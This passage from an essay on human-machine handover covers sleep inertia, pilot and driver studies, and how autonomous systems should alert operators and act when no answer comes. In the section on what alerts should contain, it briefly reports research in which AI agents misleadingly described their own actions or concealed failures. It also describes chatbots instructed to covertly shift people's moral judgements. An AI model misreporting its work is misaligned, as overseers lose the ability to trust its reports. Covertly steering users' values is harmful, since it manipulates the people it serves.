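The review does not cover moral judgement. *The Effects of 53 Hours of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgment* (2007) provides the nearest evidence. William Killgore and colleagues gave 26 soldiers a set of dilemmas when they were rested and again after 53 hours awake. Without sleep, the soldiers took longer over dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, but not over other kinds of question. This applies only loosely here, because the soldiers were exhausted but had been awake throughout, while someone roused from a bunk may be fairly well rested and still confused. The dilemmas also included all the relevant facts, which a person called in an emergency would first have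 to find out. The experiment gives a reason to expect that a hard moral question will take a sleepy person longer than a technical one, but it doesn't show that the answer will be worse.

### How long it lasts

Sleep inertia, the impairment after waking, had gone within 35 minutes in 36 of the 45 studies that timed it. Fischer and colleagues recommend that EASA take 35 minutes as the average duration, although it looks more like an upper limit for most of the studies. It may also be too low for difficult cases. Most researchers considered sleep inertia over when they could no longer detect a significant difference from normal performance, and a small experiment can miss a remaining difference.

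Some researchers instead fitted a curve to the recovery. They assumed that the impairment shrinks by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time:

impairment after t minutes = initial impairment × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the time it takes for about 63% of the impairment to disappear. Estimates of τ differ widely, and so do the amounts of impairment they leave:

| What researchers measured | τ | Left after 20 minutes | Left after 35 minutes |
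|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 18 min | 33% | 14% |
| How alert people felt | 40 min | 61% | 42% |
| Adding numbers | 70 min | 75% | 61% |

These figures come from mornings after a full night's sleep. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, since other studies that used sums found that people recovered within about half an hour. Still, the table shows that whether a person has recovered after 20 minutes depends a good deal on the task.

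The formula also explains why recovery takes longer when the initial impairment is worse. If the initial impairment doubles, it takes an extra τ × ln 2 to fall to the same level, which is about 12 minutes for the first row and 28 for the second. McHill and colleagues observed a similar pattern. Rested volunteers were back to normal in 10 to 20 minutes, but those who had been sleeping only 5.6 hours a day needed more than 70. The two groups recovered at the same rate, but the short sleepers started out much more impaired.

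According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, the worst time to wake is usually between 3 and 5 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Longer naps are generally worse. Naps of up to 20 minutes left little or no impairment, but naps of 30 minutes or more left people impaired. In one experiment, people who had napped for 30 minutes until 4 a.m. were still less alert than normal 47 minutes later.

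It is unclear whether longer naps cause more sleep inertia because they contain more deep sleep, which is the usual explanation. Six of 12 studies that looked for a link between deep sleep and sleep inertia found one. An alarm that waits for light sleep may therefore help less than intended, and in an emergency it can't wait anyway.

People are also poor judges of their own recovery. In 23 of 30 studies, how sleepy people felt did not match how well they performed. In nine of those, performance was impaired although people reported no extra sleepiness. People asked whether they are awake enough to decide will therefore sometimes sincerely say yes when they are not.

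### Taking the wheel after a nap

Wörle and colleagues tested how people take over driving after sleep in three driving-simulator studies, which Fischer and colleagues summarise. Participants slept no more than four hours the night before and arrived early in the morning, so most fell asleep easily while the car drove itself. After 15 to 20 minutes, once they were in stable but fairly light sleep, the car woke them and asked them to take over, for example because construction vehicles were blocking some of the lanes.

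With 60 seconds to respond, all the drivers took control in time, though sleep added about 3 seconds to their reactions. In the next study, drivers had only 15 seconds, and again all of them managed. These results look encouraging compared with the 7 seconds that researchers commonly give drivers who are awake, but adding a few seconds to that usual budget may not be enough.

For three to five minutes after taking over, participants kept their lane badly, with deviations of up to 25 centimetres, compared with about 5 centimetres at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% in the same simulator. They also drove more slowly throughout the ten minutes that the researchers observed. Fifteen seconds was enough time to resume control but not to drive well. A car that hands over to someone it has just woken would do better to keep its lane-keeping assistance on for several minutes.

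The studies probably understate the problem on an overnight journey, since the drivers had slept for at most 20 minutes. However, they had slept very little the night before, which makes waking harder. Drivers have also steered into a free lane thousands of times, and none of these studies asked a woken driver to weigh up an unfamiliar choice.

### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a research project to find out whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the project's experiment on waking a pilot.

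Five crews arrived at 3 a.m., after about three and a half hours' sleep, to fly an A320 simulator from Munich to Cape Verde. At 6:30 the first officer put on a sleeping mask and tried to sleep in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone. For three crews, air traffic control announced 67 minutes later that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes after the announcement, an engine caught fire. In the other two crews, the first officer slept longer, woke as planned and had been awake for about an hour when the same fire started.

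| Step, in minutes after the fire began | First officer awake about an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust reduced to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The crews with a newly woken pilot were about as fast as the others until the last step, where one crew took 11 minutes and raised the average. Without that crew, the gap shrinks to 1.3 minutes, and Fischer and colleagues point out that clearing the warning is not urgent. They conclude that sleep inertia did not slow the crews in this scenario. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both pilots' jobs and checked his own work as best he could. The captain succeeded but reported that it took more effort.

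The study was too small to rely on its finding that the crews were no slower. Fischer and colleagues had planned for ten crews, each flying both versions, but in ten months they recruited only five, and each flew one version. They could not run a statistical test, and differences between crews could easily hide an effect of sleep or be mistaken for one. One pilot in three felt unfit, but even if those three were a fair sample, the true proportion could lie anywhere between about 1% and 90%.

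The experiment also produced a mild version of the problem. The researchers had sleep recordings for two of the three woken pilots. They had slept for an average of 38 minutes and woke from the lightest stage of sleep, in the morning, about four minutes before the fire. A pilot woken from deep sleep at 4 a.m. would probably be in a worse state.

The choice of task also matters. Pilots practise handling engine fires, and an on-screen checklist leads them through the steps. An alert captain shared the work, and one said he had deliberately slowed down to give the first officer time to wake up. The timings therefore measure the crew's performance, and a good captain can hide a first officer's grogginess. The harder task was choosing another airport, and the researchers had arranged the weather so that no choice was clearly best. They did not analyse those decisions because that would have needed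 a larger sample.

Their report adds that sleep inertia generally affects speed less than accuracy, citing the project's own literature review, but that review found that it affects speed more. The timings were therefore reasonable to measure, but they came from too few crews under conditions that were too easy.

The pilots who stayed awake had trouble too. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. One pilot suggested that after a long spell alone, the pilot flying might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken.

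### What the returning person has missed

The crews whose rest period ended early said it was hard to work as a team again, partly because the first officer had just woken and partly because he had been out of the loop. In a second simulator experiment from the same project, the absent pilot stayed awake. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies each in an A350 simulator: a passenger falling seriously ill and a double hydraulic failure. The captain left the cockpit and waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar. About two minutes after the first officer pressed a call button, a researcher brought the captain back.

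Most captains found it easy to catch up on the hydraulic failure. The A350 lists active faults and their consequences on a status page, and pilots can call up earlier warnings. However, some captains said that it was different when they hadn't seen or heard the first warning, and that the screens showed the state of the aircraft but not what the first officer had already done. One captain suggested a box on the returning pilot's display summarizing the situation.

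Some first officers talked the captain through what had happened and how they had reasoned, and Niedermeier and Buch thought this very effective. When the captain worked it out alone from the screens, he learned less about his colleague's view. A spoken account has a cost, though, because it can pass on a wrong diagnosis along with the facts. (The next section takes up what a good briefing should contain.)

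The captain of flight 447 had missed the preceding events but was probably not groggy. He had left the cockpit only about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and pilots in the A320 experiment took between 10 and 20 minutes to fall asleep, so he had probably not slept. His difficulty was that the long stall warning stopped within seconds of his return, although the aircraft was still stalled, with its nose up and the engines close to full power. The warning stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected it as invalid.

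Without the history, silence would suggest that the stall had ended. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. Someone who had heard the whole sequence might have worked this out, but the two pilots who had been there didn't, and the captain had even less to go on. A short automatic record, such as "stall warning from 2:10:51, now suppressed because the speed is invalid", would have given him the missing fact without his having to ask.

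### When the choice has already narrowed

In 8 of the 18 runs in the A350 simulator, the first officer chose an airport and diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In four of those eight runs, the crew changed the decision once the captain was back on duty. The captain's judgement therefore made a difference, but it came after the aircraft had turned. Such a correction could come too late in an emergency where the aircraft can reach fewer runways with each minute of flight.

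Waiting also carried risk. One first officer with a double hydraulic failure flew on towards Iceland, away from the airports in the British Isles, so that the captain could take part in the decision. By then the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch describe this as a conflict for the pilot flying, who must either decide alone or delay. The conflict is sharper when the absent person has final responsibility, as the captain did here. An AI system that has to consult an absent operator would face the same choice, unless its designers had decided beforehand which steps it may take while it waits.

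Suppose a crew has 20 minutes before it passes the last suitable airport. If the pilot flying hesitates for three minutes before calling the resting pilot, and the procedure bars the returning pilot from decisions for 15 minutes, as it did in the A350 experiment, two minutes remain for the briefing and the decision.

People are likely to hesitate before waking a colleague, because they don't like waking others for nothing. Almost all the A350 pilots mentioned this pressure, and the first officers thought it was worse when the sleeper was the captain. In the A320 experiment, the captains quickly realised that the airport closure was a reason to end the rest period, but they were still reluctant to end it. Clear criteria help. Most A350 pilots called at once when a cockpit warning was enough to require a call, but the timing varied much more when the passenger's illness gradually worsened.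 An automatic call could remove the embarrassment, but if the criteria are too loose it will also wake people needlessly and add to their sleep debt.

Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, note that a resting pilot would have to wake, realise what was wrong and put on an oxygen mask within that time. They could not say whether this is feasible.

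In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), former CIA director Robert Gates describes a Cold War false alarm. A military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, but he decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. In a second call, the assistant put the number at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone Carter, the assistant called a third time to report that other warning systems showed no launches.

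Many accounts date the 3 a.m. call to 9 November 1979, when someone had fed exercise data into the warning computers, and Gates also blames exercise data. But that alarm came mid-morning in Washington. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, which fits the call much better.

Brzezinski had to think about this at the worst time of night, within minutes of waking. He had no history, only a number and then a larger one. We can't tell from a memoir how clearly he was thinking, but his decision to wait for confirmation gave the contrary evidence time to arrive. An organisation can make waiting for confirmation a rule in advance, so that it doesn't depend on whether the person who answers the phone thinks of it.

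### Rest, recovery, then a briefing

Airlines already have a procedure for waking a pilot. European guidance allows "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The other pilot should not hand over control for 20 minutes after the nap, and the rested pilot should then receive a briefing. Waiting to give the briefing makes sense, because a groggy person will take in less of it.

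The guidance's nap and recovery times fit the evidence less well. A 45-minute nap is long enough to produce marked sleep inertia, and a 20-minute recovery is shorter than the 35 minutes that Fischer and colleagues recommend as a reference. At 4 a.m. it could be much too short. A shorter nap would reduce the problem, but a pilot needs sleep to get through the rest of the flight. In 10 of 12 studies, a nap later improved alertness or performance for between half an hour and four hours. This compromise is tolerable because the other pilot stays on duty and the nap is brief. The manufacturers' proposal would leave one pilot alone for up to two and a half hours, which also gives the returning pilot more to catch up on.

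People also tend not to follow a fixed recovery time in an emergency. In the A350 experiment, the rule barred the returning captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes. Five of the nine captains broke it in the medical scenario and six of nine in the hydraulic one, often by starting the landing calculations. They were wide awake and knew they didn't need the recovery time. But several pilots said a fixed period would be unrealistic in real operations, and three argued that the person who wakes should judge their own readiness. Some expected adrenaline to wake them faster.

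The evidence doesn't support either idea very well. People misjudge their own recovery, as described above. Two experiments tried to create mild stress, one of them by having people put on a firefighter's jacket and hurry to the test. Neither found any benefit to performance, though both situations were far less stressful than a real engine fire. Exercise may even mislead people, since volunteers in another experiment who cycled hard for 30 seconds after waking felt less sleepy but performed no better.

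Fischer and colleagues rate short naps and caffeine highest among the available remedies, followed by light. Short naps and caffeine mostly have to be arranged before the person falls asleep. Caffeine needs 15 to 30 minutes to work, so coffee drunk on waking takes effect late, although some people drink it just before a 20-minute nap. Light can come on with the alarm, and the reviewers suggest automating it so that pilots would have to switch it off. None of these measures has been trialled in a working cockpit.

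A better use of the recovery period is to give the person tasks they can do safely. Zon and Roelen suggest that a waking pilot first read a summary of how the aircraft's condition has developed while the pilot flying completes the urgent actions, and that the joint briefing come afterwards. They also want clear guidelines on which information and decisions a newly woken pilot can handle. Horne and Moseley's experiment suggests one possible guideline, since waking impaired officers' practised routines much less than their decisions about a changing situation. A newly woken person could follow a checklist or confirm a reading while someone else, or the machine, keeps the options open for the harder decision.

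In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded that flying with one pilot awake "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as normal two-pilot flying. Their reasons included sleep inertia, the lack of a second pilot to cross-check decisions, the difficulty of detecting that a lone pilot had become incapacitated, and a lone pilot's inability to leave to use the toilet. The manufacturers had also not shared details of the systems they intend to provide. The project did not show that such flights would be more dangerous, or by how much. EASA responded by focusing its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots on duty. Any later move to smaller crews will depend on evidence that the technology improves safety on those flights first.

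## What to tell the person who must decide

Even an alert, rested operator who has reached the controls still has to learn what has happened. The captain of flight 447 got no account of the previous minute and a half. The captains in the A350 simulator learned more when a colleague talked them through events. An autonomous system that hands over a decision can have such an account ready, because it has logged everything it did.

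The message should cover, in roughly this order, what is happening, what the machine has already done, its estimates and how certain they are, what it cannot detect, the options and what each would lead to, how much time is left, and what the machine will do if nobody answers. The order follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, from facts to meaning to prediction.

### A poor alert and a better one

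Suppose a drone is searching a flooded valley with one inflatable raft on board. It finds five adults on the roof of a house (group A) and two people on the roof of a car (group B). It can reach only one group before its battery runs down, so it calls the duty coordinator. A poor alert might read:

> Target conflict. Group A selected (87%). Confirm? Yes / No

The easiest response to this alert is to click "Yes", but the coordinator cannot tell whether the 87% is the chance that the shapes on the roof are people or the chance that A is the better choice. The alert doesn't mention group B, so it's unclear what "No" would do. It also leaves out the deadline and what the drone will do if the coordinator hasn't decided by then.

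A better alert for the same case could contain these lines:

| Part of the message | Text of the alert | Level of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | Five adults on a house roof (A). Two people on a car roof (B), one probably a child. Water rising at both. One raft, and the drone can reach only one group. | Perceiving |
| What the machine has done | Found both groups at 14:02. Called a boat, due about 14:50. Raft still on board. | Perceiving |
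| What it estimates, and how surely | Without the raft, each person in A has about a 40% risk of drowning (range 25–60%), and each person in B about 90% (75–95%). | Understanding |
| What it cannot detect | Injuries. Whether anyone is inside the house. | Understanding |
| Options and consequences | Raft to A: A's five are safe, B's two face the 90% risk. Raft to B: B's two are safe, A's five face the 40% risk. | Looking ahead |
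| Time left | Answer by 14:10 (4 minutes). | Looking ahead |
| If nobody answers | The raft goes to B, under the rescue service's standing rule. | Looking ahead |

This takes a little over half a minute to read, which is reasonable when the coordinator has four minutes to decide. A countdown should also be visible throughout, because the time left determines how carefully the coordinator can read the rest.

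The line about what the machine has done needs a trustworthy source. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents described their own behaviour misleadingly or concealed failures, and they suggest checking an agent's summaries against its raw action log. Ordinary software could compile this line from the log, which would be simpler still.

Designers can easily forget the line in the alert about what the system can't detect, because without a sensor there is no reading to report. They have to write it in advance, by going through what each sensor misses. The drone's camera can't see through a roof, for example, so every alert should include a warning that it can't see inside the house.

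### Showing the plan, the reasons and the expected result

The best-known scheme for deciding what a machine should show its operator comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out three levels of information, one for each of Endsley's levels of awareness:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
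- Level 2 is its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel or terrain and the trade-offs between alternatives.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the levels in Chen and colleagues' scheme are independent, so a display can show an expected result without the reasoning behind it. The scheme was designed for operators who work alongside a robot or a planning program, so it does not single out the event's history, the deadline or the fallback, which matter a great deal to someone who has just arrived.

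Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the scheme in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. In three missions out of eight, the second plan was the right one because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intent or a new intelligence report. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of each vehicle, and the third also included uncertainties, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed.

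*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the results. The last column combines the other two, given that the agent was right in five of eight missions.

| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
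| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The fuller displays helped people tell the agent's right plans from its wrong ones. They didn't simply make people trust the agent more, which would have led them to accept more of both. People also took no longer to decide and reported no heavier workload. Uncertainty information hardly changed how often they accepted right plans, but it helped them reject wrong ones. However, the participants were college students in a simulation, and everything the agent displayed about its reasoning was accurate, which a designer can't assume of a real system.

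*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes later experiments, which gave mixed results. In a near-repeat of Mercado's study, participants again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but they took longer. In another study, participants kept track of a robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation to ask what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants understood more when the display included the robot's predictions, but adding uncertainty did not improve their understanding further. Uncertainty is most useful when it could change a choice, and these participants had no decision to make about the robot, which may explain the result.

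A third set of experiments shows how one unclear detail can spoil a good message. Participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, they were less likely to accept bad suggestions. When it also gave the age of the fog report, one hour, they did about as badly as with no reason. An hour-old report could mean that the fog had lifted or that it had settled in, and participants had to guess which. "Fog reported an hour ago, may have cleared" would have removed the ambiguity. In a follow-up where participants also had information about both routes, reasons brought little benefit and seemed to hurt those who had rated themselves as prone to complacency.

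Bhaskara concluded that giving reasons generally improves performance, but adding more information does not reliably improve it further. When time is short, Chen and colleagues suggest showing only the proposed action and the expected result, though Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. Under that suggestion, a drone with 20 seconds to spare would show two options, one consequence for each, and the fallback.

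### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Mercado's result suggests that explanations improve an operator's understanding of the machine, but other researchers find that explanations mainly make people more willing to agree with it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for this. In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right about 12 of them. Half the participants also got a written explanation.

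With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the AI's correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of its wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions improved overall only because people agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate verdicts on the car's photos and on its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined verdict. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't change participants' decisions.

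Whether this is harmful depends on how accurate the machine is. Let a be the share of cases in which its advice is right, f the share of right advice that people follow, and w the share of wrong advice that they reject. Then

share of right decisions = a × f + (1 − a) × w

For cars on which the verdicts agreed, showing the verdicts raised the share of right decisions from 70.8% to 80.0% when the machine was right, but lowered it from 37.5% to 25.0% when the machine was wrong. If the machine is right 75% of the time, people therefore make 3.8 percentage points more right decisions. If it is right 50% of the time, they make 1.6 points fewer, and the break-even point is about 58%. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less accurate machine, although they might become more suspicious of it. Machines tend to call on a person in the cases where they are least sure, so their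 advice in those cases is probably worse than their average. A display that makes advice more persuasive therefore does the most damage in those cases.

Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results. In one meta-analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not improve it further. Across another set of 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Similarly, participants in the car study made the right decision 61.8% of the time with only the combined verdict and 66.9% with the fullest display, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

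The two sides of this dispute studied different situations. Mercado's participants had information that the agent lacked. If an agent explains that it chose the fastest vehicle, an operator who knows that the commander wants to avoid attention can see what the agent left out. The car buyers had no such information. Mishra and colleagues account for their result by noting that the explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. They also cite an experiment in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they studied the model instead of the case.

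The form of the explanation also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI help in judging tutors' feedback, summarises earlier work in which explanations of cause and effect helped people notice when an AI was wrong. In the same work, misleading pictures and text misled people more when combined, but people grew suspicious when the two conflicted. This differs from the car study, where visible conflict had no effect. One possible reason is that people notice contradictory explanations more easily than differing verdicts.

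On this evidence, an alert should point to things the operator can check, such as live pictures of both roofs and the latest water-gauge reading. The machine's explanation of its reasoning is useful mainly when the operator may know something the machine left out. Mishra and colleagues also suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict implies about the system's reliability.

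### Displays that show both sides the same situation

A shared display can show the operator the machine's current picture of the situation the whole time, whereas a message arrives at one moment. The National Academies committee recommends that displays for human teams show each member what the others are looking at, how they interpret it and what they expect next. In its example, weather means flight delays to an air planner and stranded supply trucks to an army planner. Each could switch on a filter to see what the weather means for the other, then switch it off to avoid clutter.

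For a person and a machine, the equivalent is a map that marks everything the machine has detected, its planned path and its predictions. An operator may notice that something is missing from the map, which is hard to notice in a written summary. The driver in the earlier bridge example would have seen that the car's route still crossed the closed bridge. The squad robot's display also showed the robot's interpretation of what nearby soldiers were doing, so they could see if it was wrong.

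Showing people the situation can also help them more directly than explaining the machine does. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) had 90 people decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with help from a "mission computer". Only some participants saw the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry. Everyone gave a first answer before seeing the computer's. The first answers of people who had seen the conditions matched the computer's in roughly 80% to 95% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not. After seeing its answer, both groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, but the uninformed group reached that rate by switching to its answer.

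The computer in this experiment was always right, so the uninformed participants did well to switch. The study shows that people without the background tend to defer, and that the two groups' final decisions look alike. It doesn't show that informed people would catch a computer that was wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness a person and an autonomous system need to share. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) describes a theory, proposed by Neville Stanton and colleagues in 2006, that rivals Endsley's. In this theory, awareness belongs to the whole system, including its people, and the parts need compatible pictures of the situation rather than identical ones. When a pilot lowers the flaps for landing, for example, the aircraft's systems calculate the fine adjustments for its weight and angle without showing the pilot the calculations. The whole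 system works as long as the right information reaches the right person or device in time.

The two views are closer than they sound, since Endsley asks for the same understanding only of things that both sides need. The distributed view suits routine operation, when the machine doesn't have to share most details. But when a person must make a decision, responsibility for certain facts moves from the machine to that person. The coordinator doesn't need the drone's wind calculations, but does need to know that its battery allows only one trip.

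### What the machine needs to know about the operator

The right message also depends on who is reading it. Bhaskara describes a scheme by the psychologist Joseph Lyons in which the robot tells the operator about itself and its surroundings. It also reports what it has detected about the operator, including who is responsible for which task and whether the operator seems tired, stressed or overloaded. A robot that detects exhaustion could warn the operator or take on more of the work, like the adaptive automation described earlier.

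To choose what to put in a message, a machine needs to know, among other things, whether its operator is looking at the screen, which part they are looking at, and what they already know. A coordinator who was on duty when the drone found both groups doesn't need to hear about it again, but one who has just come back from a break needs to be told. The machine can record when each operator was last at the screen and mark what has changed since.

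Operators can miss information that is on their screens, so a machine can easily overestimate what they know. Repeating a known fact takes a few seconds, while leaving out one the operator missed can ruin the decision. It therefore makes sense to repeat anything the choice depends on and shorten only the background. The layout should stay the same so that operators know where to look.

The hardest thing for the machine to establish is what the operator wants. In Mercado's experiment, the agent's recommendations were wrong partly because it did not know the commander's intent. The 2018 paper on transparency proposes two-way communication. An agent might show that its plan respects three constraints, and an operator with better information could tell it to ignore one of them. In the drone's case, the software may assume that no other drone is available when the coordinator knows that one is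 five minutes away. The coordinator can't tell it so with a "Yes / No" button. The alert should list the software's main assumptions and let the operator correct them.

The same approach would catch some misunderstandings of the coordinator's answer. Before acting, the drone could display "Raft to B. A waits for the boat at 14:50", and the coordinator would have a few seconds to notice if that was not what they meant.

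There is little evidence yet that any of this improves decisions. The National Academies committee listed as open questions whether a machine's awareness of its operator improves performance and how people would understand the resulting changes in the machine's behaviour. An operator who doesn't know why today's alert is shorter than yesterday's may wonder what is missing.

### When the choice is a moral one

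A better flood forecast would narrow the drone's estimates, but it couldn't determine whether five people at moderate risk should come before two people at great risk, one of whom is probably a child. An alert about such a choice should name the people affected and the values in conflict. The drone's alert identifies the people but not the conflict, so it needs another line after the options: "At stake: helping more people, or helping those in greater danger, one probably a child."

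The alert also has to keep facts apart from the machine's way of valuing them. Suppose the drone's software ranks the options by expected lives saved, and assume that the raft saves everyone who gets it. With the estimates above, the results are:

- Raft to A: 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 lives
- Raft to B: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 lives

The software would choose A based on an estimated risk of 40% in group A. It would choose B if that risk were below 36%, which is well inside the estimate's range of 25% to 60%. The ranking also assumes a moral rule, that every life counts equally and nothing else counts. Under the rescue service's standing rule, which puts the greatest danger first, B would come first on the same figures. "Group A selected (87%)" leaves out both the doubtful estimate and the moral rule. If the alert shows a ranking at all, it should state what the ranking measures, for example "Expected lives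 saved: A 2.0, B 1.8". The coordinator can then accept the estimates and still reject the rule.

Wording can also push people towards one option. "Abandon the child" and "let five people drown" would each describe a possible outcome, but would also make that option harder to choose. A better alert describes both options in the same form, stating who is safe and what risk the others face.

Several experiments show that advice from a machine can shift people's moral judgements. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally killing an innocent person, and the other from consequences, such as saving the most lives. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, averaging two or three exchanges per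 dilemma, and judged them again.

People moved towards the principle of the chatbot they had talked to. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations both in how strongly they favoured rules and in how strongly they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still substantial, at 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment makes it less likely that memory explains the whole effect, since the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies.

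*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found something similar with 53 people. Each discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four with a neutral one. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient in line with the first chatbot's instructions, and the shift was larger two weeks later. They rated the two chatbots equally convincing and did not realise that one was trying to persuade them. Their views on punishment did not change.

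These chatbots were instructed to argue for a position, and advice without such instructions may have less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people facing a decision about being generous to others talked it over with a chatbot or another participant, or got no advice. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed what they did when real rewards were at stake. Changing what people call right seems easier than changing what they do when they stand to lose something. An operator deciding about a rescue is somewhere between these two cases, because the decision has real consequences, but for other people.

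### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a machine's recommendation can shift a moral judgement, the operator should see the options before the recommendation. Some evidence for this order comes from decisions with right answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared a display that recommended an answer with one that helped people examine possible answers. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them more inclined to accept an answer. An organisation's accuracy figures would not show this change. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists shifted their estimates towards an AI's prediction whether or not it was accurate, and that time pressure made this worse. An operator called in an emergency will usually be under time pressure too.

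Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose letting the person decide whether and when to see the machine's recommendation. For moral choices, hiding the recommendation until the person has answered seems a sensible default.

People who commit to a view before getting advice can still be swayed by it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people two well-known dilemmas: whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Participants answered, rated their confidence, and then read a counterargument that ChatGPT had written against their choice. About a third reversed their judgement each time, 42 people in the first dilemma and 48 in the second.

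People who were less confident at first, or who found the question harder, were more likely to change their minds. General trust in AI made no difference. No comparison group read a person's counterargument or simply answered twice, so some people might have switched anyway. A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may have met a good argument for the first time. But the program argued against whatever answer people gave, so a change of mind didn't show that the new answer was better. An operator who asks for objections should therefore get the main objection to each option, not only to the one they chose.

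People who are committed to their first answer may reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers to reasoning puzzles in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and those with the highest confidence 35.9%. This link remained after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right. The study had only 27 participants, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that people who are firmly committed to a wrong answer are hard to correct.

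The designer can reduce this problem by separating facts from advice. If the drone's microphone picks up voices inside the house, the software should tell the coordinator before they choose, because that changes the estimate of how many people are at risk. Its recommendation of A can wait until the coordinator has answered. Recording both the first answer and the final one also shows how often the recommendation changes the coordinator's mind.

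## What the machine should do while it waits for an answer

The drone's alert ended with its fallback, which was to send the raft to group B if nobody answered by 14:10. Every machine that calls on a person needs to state a fallback like this, because operators fall asleep, lose their connection or have another emergency. If the designers leave it out, the machine will still do something when no answer comes, but its action will be one that nobody chose.

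### Five possible fallbacks

| Fallback | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The question was a double-check and the machine can probably cope | The doubt behind the question was justified |
| Hold | Stopping costs little and the situation is stable | The machine is in the way, or things get worse |
| Move to a safe state | A safe place exists and the machine can reach it unaided | There is no such place, or getting there requires the answer |
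| Take the least irreversible option | Someone could undo one option more easily than the others | Every option is permanent |
| Pass the question to another person | The first operator is asleep, away or cut off | The same event has overloaded everyone |

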